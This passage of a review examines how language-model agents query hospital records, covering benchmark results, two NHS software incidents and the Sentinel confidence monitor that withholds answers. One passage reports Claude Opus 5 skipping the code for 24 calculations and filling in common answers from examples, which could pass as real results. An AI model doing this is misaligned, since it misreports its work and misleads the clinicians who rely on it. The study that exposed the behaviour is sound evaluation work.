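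Rerunning a question would still be worthwhile, because a changed answer is a good reason to suspect an error. A rerun won't expose the error if the agent applies the same wrong rule each time. The published figures don't show how often an agent that failed four times gave the same wrong answer, so the exact share of errors that a rerun would catch is unknown.

Asking an agent to review its own work has had mixed results. Ziletti and colleagues at Bayer tested a prompt that told agents to criticize their interpretation, study design and result. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by seven or eight percentage points in one agent framework but did not help consistently in the others. The prompt increased tool calls by 27% on average.

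### What the agents got wrong

The researchers also sorted 3,814 failed runs by Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4.1 into six categories. Kimi-K2.5's most common errors were misreading the question (37.9%) and failing to find the right medical codes (28.6%). GPT-4.1's were faulty SQL logic (41.1%) and, again, failing to find the right codes (32.1%). The expert reviewers in the three earlier studies found the same kinds of error.

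These shares are rough estimates. The researchers read just over 50 failures per model and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label most of the rest, although people reviewed the doubtful cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these questions itself, and the researchers don't report how often its labels matched a person's.

One EHR-Complex question asked for the five diagnosis codes recorded for the most patients who had a blood pH test. The agent joined the tests to the diagnoses and counted rows instead of patients. Very sick patients have their blood pH measured repeatedly, so the agent counted each of their diagnoses many times. Its list included acute respiratory failure and acidosis, while the correct list included a history of smoking. The same error listed patient 2 twice in the short metformin query, but here it made a general hospital population look like intensive care patients.

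Another question was how patients with ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents along, had come to the hospital. The agent looked up the codes and found both ICD-9 and ICD-10 versions, but its query used only three ICD-10 codes, which left out everyone with the older ICD-9 codes.

In a third case, the agent took "care unit" to mean an intensive care unit, searched the table of intensive care stays and returned five intensive care units. The right answer was a list of ordinary wards, such as general medicine, which that table doesn't contain.

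### Are the reference answers right?

A low score could also mean that the questions are faulty. To check this, two reviewers with medical AI backgrounds examined 500 of the 954 questions that the four commercial configurations had failed. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 475 (95%) valid.

The reviewers' agreement was weaker than the 95% suggests. One flagged 25 questions and the other 24, but they disagreed on 35, so they both flagged only seven of the same questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.25, although it tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. The reviewers also saw the reference SQL alongside each question, which may have made the SQL's interpretation of the question seem more natural than it would to someone reading the question alone.

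Even so, faulty questions can't account for most of the failures. Removing all 954 questions would raise Qwen3.5-397B's score from about 60% to at most 79%.

Exact matching is a more serious problem. The software marked the agent's answer wrong on a question that asked for the five drugs most often prescribed to a group of patients. The agent named the first four correctly, and its fifth drug was tied with the one in the reference answer. It also left out the number of prescriptions, which the question hadn't clearly asked for.

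The reference answer isn't always the one a clinician would want, either. For the blood pH question, the correct list includes high blood pressure twice, under its ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. This is correct for a question about codes but unhelpful to someone who wants to know the most common conditions. In another case, the reference query matched only prescriptions with the exact name "Acetaminophen", while the agent's query matched any drug name containing the word. The agent's answer was still wrong because the agent also used a much broader set of asthma codes than the question specified. But its drug search would have been better for a question about liver damage, since many combination products contain acetaminophen, just as patient 4's tablet contained metformin.

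### Template questions and a familiar database

Few clinicians would ask some of these questions. One is about the average time from a stay with a history of smoking and a cholesterol ratio test to a later stay with a test for inflammation. The wording can also be unclear. "Initial admission" in the template about days between stays means the first stay that meets the conditions, but "first hospitalization" in the diverticulosis question means the patient's first stay of any kind. An agent has to infer this difference from the wording, and getting it wrong produced an answer of 771 instead of 250.

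The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, on 6,000 of Kimi-K2.5's successful runs on the training questions, and its average score rose from 0.36 to 0.55. This is encouraging for hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers. But the training and test questions came from the same process and the same database, so the model may have learned the style of the test, and the gain may not carry over to questions from a hospital's own staff.

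All the records come from one Boston hospital, and many models' training data included information about its database. Another hospital's tables would have names that were not in the training data, so the models could be less accurate there.

ClinSQL, the test from Shen and colleagues mentioned earlier, avoids templates. Its experts chose a real patient from MIMIC-IV and wrote a question about similar patients. For an 81-year-old woman, they asked how many women aged 76 to 86 returned to the hospital within 30 days of a stay for a heart attack, counting only Medicare patients transferred from another hospital. This is much closer to what a doctor might ask than a question built from a template.

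ClinSQL also replaces exact matching with a list of criteria for each question, and a model judges whether the answer meets them. An answer that fails an essential criterion fails overall, even if it meets the others. GPT-5-mini's results scored highest, at 74.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% on easy questions and 67.2% on hard ones, far above its 31% on EHR-Complex. The marking probably explains part of the difference. ClinSQL checks the format of results and whether the values are clinically plausible, and a silent error can pass both checks. Neither score directly estimates how often a clinician would get a correct answer, because exact matching rejects some good answers and plausibility checks accept some bad ones.

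### Newer models and written definitions

Nobody seems to have published EHR-Complex scores for the models released in the second half of 2026, but two related tests include newer models.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of medical tasks from Microsoft, tested six agents on 51 questions that required queries and calculations over patient records. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly, whether it received them all at once or in five batches. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, answered 48 correctly in batches but only 27 when it received them all at once. In the latter case, it didn't write code for 24 of the calculations and instead filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Anyone who read those answers without checking the code could have mistaken them for real results.

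Opus 5.5's perfect score shows that a model can now handle this kind of work very well, but the agents were given worked examples that showed which conventions to follow. The same model did less well when it had to decide for itself what to look for. Liu and colleagues hid errors such as impossible measurements in eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total, and Opus 5.5 found all the errors it was required to find in only four of eight tasks.

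*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) also found that conventions matter. It tested agents on writing code for 28 standard research measures, almost all on MIMIC-IV, including SOFA, a score of organ failure in intensive care. GPT-5.5 matched 77% of the reference values on average without written guidance, and 88% with guidance that two clinicians had reviewed. Full agreement was still rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini together passed every check in 25 of 280 runs with guidance and 13 of 280 without. The corresponding counts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 37 and 25.

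In a smaller experiment with eight of the measures, giving the two OpenAI models only the clinical rules raised their average from 61% to 77%. Adding details of the database, such as the numbers that identify each test, raised it only to 79%. The agents could mostly find the data without help, but they needed to be given the researchers' definitions. He and colleagues' experiment with vaccine reports, in which written rules helped far more than a repair loop, is consistent with this.

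A written definition can be questionable. The reference code for SOFA gives an organ a score of zero, which means normal, if its measurements are missing. An agent that follows this rule will make some untested patients look healthier than they are. Clinicians on the M4Bench team noted this problem, but the team kept the rule for now because changing it would have altered what the test measures and required rerunning the affected tasks.

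### When the question starts out vague

EHR-Complex gives the agent its whole question at once, but clinicians often work out what they want as they go. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents EHR-ChatQA, a test in which a second language model plays a user who starts with a vague question. The test has 366 tasks on small public versions of MIMIC-IV and eICU. The researchers renamed every table and column because they had found that models had often memorized the original names.

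In 286 of the tasks, the user adds conditions one at a time. On these, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, succeeded in 81.3% of attempts. It solved 96.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 57.7% in all five. In the other 80 tasks, the user changes course depending on what the agent finds, for example by asking about a generic drug after a search for the brand name returns nothing. On these, o4-mini succeeded in 35.8% of attempts and solved only 7.5% of the tasks in all five. The models tested are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

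Lee, Chay and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so they attribute the variation between attempts to the simulated user's changing wording. They read failed conversations with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared tasks that the agent always failed with those it sometimes solved. Just over half of the consistent failures came from not finding all the database's terms for something, such as the brand name Coumadin for the blood thinner warfarin. Three-quarters of the inconsistent failures came from errors in the SQL, often because the agent had lost track of an earlier condition.

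In the paper's example, a user first asks for patients with diabetes. If the user then asks "How many of those are over 65?", the agent keeps both conditions. If the user instead says "And what about their age, specifically over 65?", the agent may drop the diabetes condition and search the whole patient population.

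## Two English incidents in which rules run over patient records went wrong

Tests such as EHR-Complex count wrong answers but don't measure what happens when someone acts on them. Two incidents in England, neither involving a language model, show what can happen. In both, people wrote the rules, and ordinary software applied them to patient records for years, producing believable results.

### A heart-risk calculator that misread the record

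QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In 2016 national guidance was that family doctors (GPs) should offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk was above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%.

About 2,600 practices had the QRISK2 calculator inside SystmOne, a record system made by TPP. SystmOne could fill in the calculator from the codes in a patient's record, but those codes were in a vocabulary called CTV3, while QRISK2 used an older one called Read 2. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were already missing from the tool before it became part of SystmOne, and that errors in mapping one vocabulary to the other made the problem worse.

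The mapping errors had much the same effect as an incomplete concept set. If the mapping leaves out a code for an irregular heartbeat, for example, the calculator treats a patient with that code as not having the condition and gives a score that is too low. A code mapped to the wrong condition can make the score too high. The regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that there were code mapping errors and that scores could be too high or too low.

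Some of the errors dated from 2009. TPP identified them in April 2016 and put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports that the MHRA heard of the problem on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. TPP then disabled the calculator on the MHRA's instructions. *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, in the magazine Pulse, reports GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. TPP had fixed the calculator by 9 June.

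The MHRA called the overall risk to patients low, and tests suggested the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. But even a small error could change the advice given to a patient near the threshold for statins. A patient with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might never be told about the drugs, while a patient whose score was 30% instead of 25% would get the same advice either way. Grant Ingrams, a GP leader, told Pulse there was "potential harm both ways", from a missed heart attack risk or from the side effects of an unnecessary drug.

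### What the doctors had to do

*In full*, a letter from David Geddes of NHS England to the affected practices, lists four groups of patients to review. The first group combined untreated patients whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more with untreated patients whose medical condition justified statins whatever their score. The other three were untreated patients whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, patients on statins whose score had fallen below 10%, and patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had crossed 20%.

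The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a patient could cross a threshold simply by getting older. The lists therefore can't show how many people had the wrong treatment because of the fault.

Patients already on statins were harder to reassess because the drug had lowered their cholesterol, and nobody could calculate what their score would have been without it. The letter advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it.

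Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices had until 31 October 2017, 18 months after TPP identified the errors, to start any treatment that patients needed. Practices could claim £6.50 per affected patient for the work, from money that TPP provided.

Geddes's letter explains that scores were unaffected if a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details by hand. Comparing the same test patients' scores with and without this step could have exposed the fault years earlier. The test patients would have needed to cover every relevant code, because a healthy patient with none of the faulty codes would have had the same score each time.

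### The breast screening invitations of 2018

England's breast screening programme invites women for an X-ray every three years between the ages of about 50 and 70. On 2 May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women without their final invitation, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2018). He said that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. Hunt also cautioned that this range came from statistical modelling rather than patient reviews, and that experts disagreed about the benefit of screening at that age, according to the text on the website of Richard Drax, a member of Parliament. Two days later, Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) warned that people were already reporting the estimate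 as fact.

Hunt also ordered an inquiry. In December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the software had broadly worked as its designers intended and that the main problem was a sentence in a document.

Most screening units work through the GP practices in their area on a three-year cycle and invite women in batches. Since the programme began in 1988, most units have selected women by year of birth, which means that everyone born in the same year counts as the same age. In November 2013 a new service specification, the document that sets out what units must provide, told them to keep inviting women every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". Nobody changed the software to match. In simplified form, these are the two upper age limits:

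```sql
-- The software: year of screening minus year of birth
WHERE EXTRACT(YEAR FROM screening_date)
      - EXTRACT(YEAR FROM date_of_birth) <= 70

-- The 2013 specification: not yet 71 on the day
WHERE screening_date < date_of_birth + INTERVAL '71 years'
```

A hypothetical woman born on 15 November 1945 is 67 when her practice's turn for invitations comes in March 2013, and 70 when it comes again in March 2016. Under the specification, she should get another invitation in 2016. But the software calculates her age as 2016 minus 1945, which is 71, and leaves her out. A language model asked for "women aged 50 to 70" could reasonably write a query using either calculation, and both would run.

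The University of Oxford estimates that the difference affected about one in six women reaching the age of 70. A third of women had their last invitation in the year they turned 68, and half of those had not yet had that year's birthday. Selecting by year of birth made invitations start and stop six months earlier on average, without reducing their number. There is no good evidence on whether the earlier timing was better or worse for women.

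### Why officials blamed the computer

Officials checking the data against the specification first suspected that AgeX, an Oxford-run trial of screening for women just outside the usual age range, was removing women of 70 from the ordinary programme. From 2009, an algorithm in the invitation software randomly assigned each batch to include either women aged 47 to 49 or women aged 71 to 73, with age again based on year of birth. It treated the woman in the example as 71, so in a participating area she had only a 50% chance of another invitation.

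The trial team told Public Health England, the agency leading the investigation, that the algorithm matched the way the programme had always worked. A senior member of the agency's quality assurance staff gave similar advice. But the agency followed internal legal advice and treated the 2013 wording as the standard.

The review disputed this because it found no sign that anyone had meant to change the policy. There had been no ministerial decision, no consultation and no instruction to the screening units. The units' letters also still told women that they would not automatically get an invitation if they would be 70 or over in three years. The review argued that "there was no incident" if the specification changed neither the policy nor what women could reasonably expect.

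Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) agrees that the main cause was a mismatch between two definitions of age, but calls the incident a system failure that affected over 120,000 women. The disagreement is about which definition was right, and inspecting the code could not have settled that.

The review found that about 5,000 women missed invitations over nine years under either definition, and it attributed most of these cases to the way staff had to use the systems. Staff typed the same details into two programs and had to run separate monthly reports to find women who had moved between practices. Some units also fell behind schedule, so a woman could pass the age limit before she was invited.

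The review found one true conflict between the trial's algorithm and the invitations. In its example, a unit screens a batch in December 2015 and January 2016, and staff enter January 2016 as the batch date. The software subtracts 70 from 2016 and treats anyone born before 1946 as too old for the ordinary programme. A woman born on 15 December 1945 could lose her invitation for 1 December 2015, when she was 69. In 2009, the company that maintained the software questioned this use of the batch date, but the government's product owner told it to carry on. Oxford's account, however, dates the only relevant software error to July 2016.

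### How the estimates shrank

| Date in 2018 | Women affected | Lives possibly shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | 450,000 | 135 to 270 |
| 4 June | Up to 174,000, of whom up to 130,000 were alive | Fewer than 75 |
| 13 December | About 122,000 | 0 to 34 |

Hunt gave the June figures in an update to Parliament, as recorded by Parallel Parliament. The last estimate of harm comes from *Independent Breast Screening Review* (Brine, 2018), a ministerial statement made before doctors had finished reviewing individual cases. The first total was so high partly because Hunt had chosen the largest possible figure to avoid missing anyone, and it included women who had died or moved away.

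The search for affected women also ran rules over patient records, and it went wrong too. Public Health England wrote to about 196,000 women and later found that it had wrongly included 74,000 of them. The review thought that another 55,000 should not have received a letter, because they had been due their extra invitation before the 2013 specification existed. If the review is right, the agency wrongly told about two-thirds of the women that they might have missed a screening.

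A single test case, a woman of 70 whose birthday falls late in the year, could have revealed the mismatch in 2013. In March 2017 a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software ignored the month of birth and asked the supplier to correct it. The supplier replied, correctly, that the software was working as designed, but nobody compared the design with the specification.

Routine statistics were too coarse to reveal the mismatch. These women were a tiny share of everyone screened, and the performance measure for "53 to 70" didn't define 70 either. Officials found the mismatch only when a new system, introduced in 2016, let them see women's ages at invitation nationwide. Since September 2018 the software has used exact dates of birth.

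### Four routes from a wrong query to a patient

When a query wrongly leaves a patient off a list, as with patient 4 in the metformin example or the 5,000 women who should have had another screening, clinicians are unlikely to notice. The patient might, but only if she knows what should have happened. The review surveyed women thought to have missed their final invitation, and only 14% of the 2,496 who replied had realised this before the news broke. Some had assumed they were too old. A more reliable safeguard is a second list drawn up in a different way, such as the monthly reports that units run to find overdue women.

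A query can also put the wrong patient on a list. *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care* (Jukaku and Lamba, 2025) describes the death of Alexander Reid, a 28-year-old man who received an early invitation for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. In 2004, when he was 11, a clinician had recorded his height as 145 cm and his weight as 145 kg. This gave a body mass index of 69, and 17 years later the system still classed him as vulnerable.

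He had his first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March. In April, officials advised against that vaccine for healthy people under 30, but said that anyone who had already had one dose should have the second. He had his second dose in May and died six weeks later of a rare clotting disorder caused by the vaccine. The original mistake was in the data rather than the query, but a rule that rejected impossible values or ignored measurements from childhood would have kept him off the list. A clinician who meets the patient has a good chance of noticing this kind of error if they check why the patient is on the list.

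Sometimes the error is a wrong value for one patient, as with QRISK2. A doctor who knows the patient may question a value far from what they expect, or notice that a diagnosis is missing from the calculator, but is much less likely to question a score of 9% that should be 11%.

Finally, a query can produce a wrong count or rate that guides a decision about many people. The 450,000 figure led to a national announcement, and screening staff worked evenings and weekends to offer extra appointments. No individual patient or doctor can see that such a number is wrong, but an analyst might find the error by recalculating the number from another source.

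### Why a lack of reported harm is weak evidence

None of the tests and trials of query-writing models described so far reports an injured patient. Most of them could not have found one, because they ran on de-identified copies of old records, where no treatment depends on the answer. The Nottinghamshire trial of ClinQueryAgent involved working NHS staff, but its developers measured accuracy, ratings and clicks rather than what happened to patients. Even if someone had followed up all 354 chats and found no harm, the true rate of harm could have been as high as about 1 in 118 chats, at 95% confidence.

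Incident reports depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. Magrabi, Baker and Sinha (2015), in *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT*, analysed all the safety events reported to that programme between 2005 and 2011. Most were technical failures, although events involving human error were more likely to harm patients. A frozen screen is easy to report, but the QRISK2 fault was present for the last three of those years and TPP did not identify it until 2016.

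Even when a patient is harmed, it is hard to trace the harm to a query. Someone who has a stroke after a falsely low score might have had it anyway, since statins reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. According to an opinion piece from BCS, the British professional body for computing, people also tend to blame the nurse or doctor rather than the computer.

Errors in model-written queries may be harder to trace than the fault in either English incident. SystmOne applied the same mapping in every practice and kept the scores in patients' records, so TPP could list the people affected once it had found the problem. A model writes a new query for each question, and two users who ask the same thing may get different code. Finding one faulty query doesn't reveal the others, and unless the hospital has kept the query and its results, nobody can work out which patients it missed.

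## Sentinel and the scoring of tools that may refuse to answer

A tool that abstains when it is likely to be wrong can keep some wrong answers from reaching clinicians and affecting patients. But a tool that refuses too often is useless, so its developers have to decide how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) express this trade-off as a number in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. Their system, Sentinel, monitors an agent that queries patient records and can stop it early or withhold its answer.

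### Questions with no answer, or more than one

One question in EHRSQL, the benchmark based on questions from hospital staff, asks when patient 73652 will next visit the hospital. MIMIC-III has no table of future appointments, so the question is unanswerable from that database. A model that writes a query anyway has to substitute other data, such as the date of the patient's latest stay. In a similar example from *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a query for a patient's address returns the place the patient was admitted from and labels it "address".

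Other questions have more than one answer. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives the example "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" Atopic dermatitis is a form of eczema that often starts in childhood. A 40-year-old diagnosed at six counts if "over 18" refers to age now, but not if it refers to age at diagnosis.

The database can answer either version of this question once the user chooses one, so refusing it outright would be wasteful. The EHR-ChatQA test from Lee and colleagues lets the agent ask the user. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's method helps decide when to ask. A model writes several interpretations of a question and then several queries for each. If the interpretations differ in meaning, the tool should ask the user which one they meant. If queries for the same interpretation give different answers, the model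 is unreliable on that question and a person should review the query. The quarter of questions with both problems contained 51% of the errors.

### The first tests of refusal

For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a South Korean university hospital to avoid vague questions and questions that needed outside knowledge. Some staff asked them anyway. The researchers kept these questions and others that the databases couldn't answer, such as whether a patient had signed a consent form. Unanswerable questions made up a third of the validation and test sets.

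The researchers then trained T5, a small language model, to write SQL and added a way to refuse questions. A language model writes a query piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. Entropy measures how widely that probability is spread across the options. The software discarded any query whose entropy rose above a threshold at any point. On MIMIC-III, this raised the share of given answers that were right from 64.0% to 88.8%, while the share of answerable questions that the model got right fell only from 95.4% to 91.1%. However, the researchers set the threshold using the proportion of questions that were unanswerable, which was a third, and a hospital wouldn't know that proportion.

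The unanswerable questions were also easy to recognize. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the word "department" in 39 unanswerable questions and only one answerable question. Adding a filter for such words and phrases to an existing method raised its F1 for answering questions correctly from 22.3% to 93.2%. A tool could therefore do well on this test without knowing what the database contains.

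*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) includes harder questions about plausible but nonexistent columns. One was about the average "attendance capacity" of an orchestra's shows. The database recorded attendance but not capacity, and a model's query returned the average attendance, 1326.4, which is a plausible answer to the question.

### The Reliability Score

TrustSQL also introduced the Reliability Score, which gives each response a number of points and takes the average.

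| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Refusal | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −λ | −λ |

The penalty λ (lambda) is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If λ is 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

Suppose a tool receives 100 questions, of which 20 are unanswerable. Of the 80 answerable questions, it answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses 10. Of the 20 unanswerable questions, it refuses 15 and answers 5. The tool earns 75 points and makes 15 mistakes, so its score is (75 − 15λ) ÷ 100. That is 0.60 when λ is 1, 0.15 when λ is 4 and −0.60 when λ is 9.

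A tool that refused all 100 questions would score 0.20 at every λ, because it would be right to refuse 20 of them. The example tool is therefore worth using when λ is 1, but when λ is 4 the hospital would do better with no answers. Lee and colleagues treat any score above zero as good enough for use, since the benefits then exceed the harms. Refusing everything is a better standard to beat, because a hospital can do that without buying a tool. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, half of which were unanswerable, the best method scored 0.47 when λ was 10, while refusing everything scored 0.50.

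### How sure a tool should be before it answers

The score also implies a rule for when to answer. Let p be the probability that the tool's answer is right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, while refusing an answerable question earns nothing. The tool should therefore answer only if

p − λ(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ).

The tool should answer only if its answer has at least a 50% chance of being correct when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 4 and 90% when λ is 9. Computer scientists call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

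The rule is slightly too lenient when there is some chance, ε, that the question is unanswerable, because refusing could then earn a point. The threshold should rise to (λ + ε) ÷ (1 + λ). With λ at 1 and a one-in-five chance that the question is unanswerable, the tool should be at least 60% sure before answering. In Sentinel's tests, this correction changed no score by more than 0.01.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a tool reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, it will give many answers it should withhold. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that two common measures of confidence were too high. The most accurate estimate combined ratings from GPT-4o and Claude. With a target of at most 30% wrong answers, the tool using that estimate answered only 27% of questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong.

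### The 2024 contest

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that eight teams completed, scored by the Reliability Score with λ set to 10. The test had 1,167 questions about the 100-patient version of MIMIC-IV, of which 233 (20%) were unanswerable. M3's test drew on the same questions, and the small open model in that test refused 69 of 100 unanswerable ones.

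The table shows the top four teams. The number of mistakes follows from how much each team's score fell as the penalty rose.

| Team | Main reasons for refusing | Score | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research and KAIST | The model judged the question unanswerable or was unsure, or the query failed or found nothing | 0.81 | 8 |
| PromptMind | Three models did not all agree | 0.75 | 9 |
| ProbGate | The model gave its own query a low probability | 0.74 | 9 |
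| KU-DMIS | Repeated attempts gave different queries | 0.59 | 15 |
| (Refusing everything) | | 0.20 | 0 |

Eight mistakes in 1,167 questions is a very good result, but the contest was easier than hospital use. The teams had 5,124 training questions, which covered 100 of the 134 types of answerable question in the test. The winning team also used the test questions, though not the answers (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*). They trained GPT-3.5 on the training set, had it pick out test questions that looked unanswerable, and trained it again with those added. The organizers warn that this may not work for a live tool, whose questions aren't known in advance.

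Most of the winning team's improvement in score came from a simple filter that refused to answer whenever a query failed or returned nothing. On the practice questions, this filter raised their model's score from −0.70 to 0.85, and an entropy threshold raised it to 0.89. In a clinic, though, the refusal filter would also withhold every empty result that was correct.

*ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable questions only after the model was trained on answerable ones. A hospital that used the model without this training would have had little basis for setting a threshold for refusing to answer.

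### How Sentinel works

Sentinel uses two small text classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, and leaves the agent and its queries unchanged. The classifiers read the question and, after each step, the agent's reasoning, queries and results so far. One estimates the probability that the database can answer the question, and the other the probability that the agent's answer will be right.

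To train the classifiers, Song and colleagues ran the agent on 6,179 EHRSQL questions about MIMIC-III. They cut each record of the agent's work at every step and labelled each piece with the eventual outcome, so that the classifiers could learn which early signs tend to precede a wrong answer.

Sentinel can intervene at three points:

- **Before the agent starts.** The first classifier reads the question alone and can refuse it before the agent runs a query. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly refused at most 0.5% of answerable questions in a separate set of 2,160.
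- **While the agent works.** Sentinel stops the agent if the question begins to look unanswerable. An optional setting also stops the agent if a right answer becomes too unlikely.
- **After the agent has an answer.** Sentinel applies Chow's rule and withholds the answer if its probability of being right is below λ ÷ (1 + λ).

The second classifier's estimates needed correcting before this last check. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, only 71% of the answers that the classifier rated at least 90% likely to be correct were right. The researchers used the set of 2,160 questions to convert such ratings into realistic probabilities.

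One question asked for the prescriptions that a patient had received in another department, which the database doesn't record. The agent ran six queries, found no prescriptions for the patient and gave up at the seventh step. The first classifier had put the chance that the question was answerable below 0.1% from the start, so Sentinel would have avoided all seven steps. The classifier may have responded only to the wording, since Yang and colleagues found that "department" was the clearest sign of an unanswerable question.

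### What Sentinel gained

The researchers tested Sentinel on 2,101 new questions with five agents. The table shows the scores for the agent that used GPT-4o.

| λ | Required probability | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with Sentinel | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −1.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When λ was 1, Sentinel cut the share of questions that received an answer (the coverage) from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of those answers from 54% to 69%. For every 100 questions, GPT-4o alone gave about 45 right answers and 39 wrong ones. With Sentinel, it gave about 38 right and 17 wrong. Removing 22 wrong answers was worthwhile even though 7 right ones were lost, but almost a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

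At 69% accuracy, there are about 2.2 right answers for each wrong one, so under Chow's rule, giving these answers is better than refusing every question only if λ is below 2.2.

At the higher penalties, Sentinel refused almost everything because only three of GPT-4o's answers had an estimated probability above 0.9. Refusing was correct and avoided the score of −3.02, but the tool would have been almost useless to a clinic. Sentinel can identify an agent that isn't good enough for a task without being able to improve it.

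Nearly all the gain came from the final check. Optional early stopping mainly saved time, cutting GPT-4o's steps by 13% without lowering its score when λ was 1.

### Reasons for caution about the result

The size of the gain depends heavily on how the answers are marked. EHRSQL requires an exact match, which can reject 90 when the stored answer is 90.0. Song and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two results meant the same thing. Switching from GPT-4o-mini's judgments to exact matching lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers with Sentinel from 69% to 52%, and reduced the system's advantage over refusing every question from 0.21 to 0.03.

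The true figure is probably closer to 69%. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini that had failed the exact match. They agreed on 93, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on 69 of those. The judge rejected 13 good answers and accepted 11 bad ones, so it didn't inflate the total. Still, Sentinel was trained partly on the verdicts of a judge that was wrong on about a quarter of these difficult cases.

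The test also provides little evidence about unanswerable questions, because only 60 of the 2,101 questions (3%) were unanswerable. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if a third of the questions were unanswerable, Sentinel's advantage over refusing every question fell to 0.12. The unanswerable questions in the training data came from only about 16 short templates, and a simple word-counting method detected them almost as well as Sentinel's classifier did.

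All five agents used older models, and a better agent would clear the thresholds more often. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 51 correct answers out of 51 in Microsoft's test, which suggests how much models have improved. But better agents may also be harder to monitor. Sentinel's second classifier was best at spotting the errors of the weakest agents, which left failed queries in their work. Given a right and a wrong answer from Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, it rated the right one higher 92% of the time. For GPT-4o it did so 76% of the time, and 71% when it used only the question. Song and colleagues explain that GPT-4o's failures look like its successes, and they expect the signal to fade as agents improve. A silent error, such as a missing drug name in the metformin query, leaves little in the agent's work for a classifier to detect.

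A hospital would also have to collect new training data for each agent, consisting of thousands of questions with known answers. The researchers didn't compare Sentinel with other methods of estimating confidence, so a simpler one, such as requiring several models to agree, might work just as well.

### Which bad questions are hardest to detect

Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested refusal on a wider range of questions in *Query Carefully*. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, that a database of cancer biomarkers couldn't answer as asked. The database contains research data on genes and tumors, not patient records. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the table descriptions and rules for when to refuse.

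With the rules alone, the model detected 37% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt also included examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, it detected almost 80%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. The true detection rate may be lower, because the unanswerable examples in each prompt were the ones most similar to the question being tested, chosen from the other 79 test questions.

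The model was nearly perfect at detecting questions about columns that didn't exist, which it could check against the table descriptions. It detected only half of the questions about values that weren't in the database, such as genes in "Martian cancer tissues", because the descriptions list the columns but not their contents. If a drug search uses a brand name that the hospital never records and the model doesn't detect this, the query will run and return zero patients, and a clinician could conclude that nobody is on the drug.

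Questions that could refer to several columns were the hardest, with a detection rate of 30%. One example was a request for "the score" of a gene in lung cancer when the database held more than one. The model usually picked one of the matching columns and wrote the query. In the UCSF study, GPT-4o similarly had to choose between two MELD scores.

Saxer and colleagues also tried a repair loop like EHRAgent's. It eliminated database errors but increased the number of wrong results. When a repair makes a failed query run without correcting it, the user gets a wrong answer with no warning instead of no answer, which would have been harmless.

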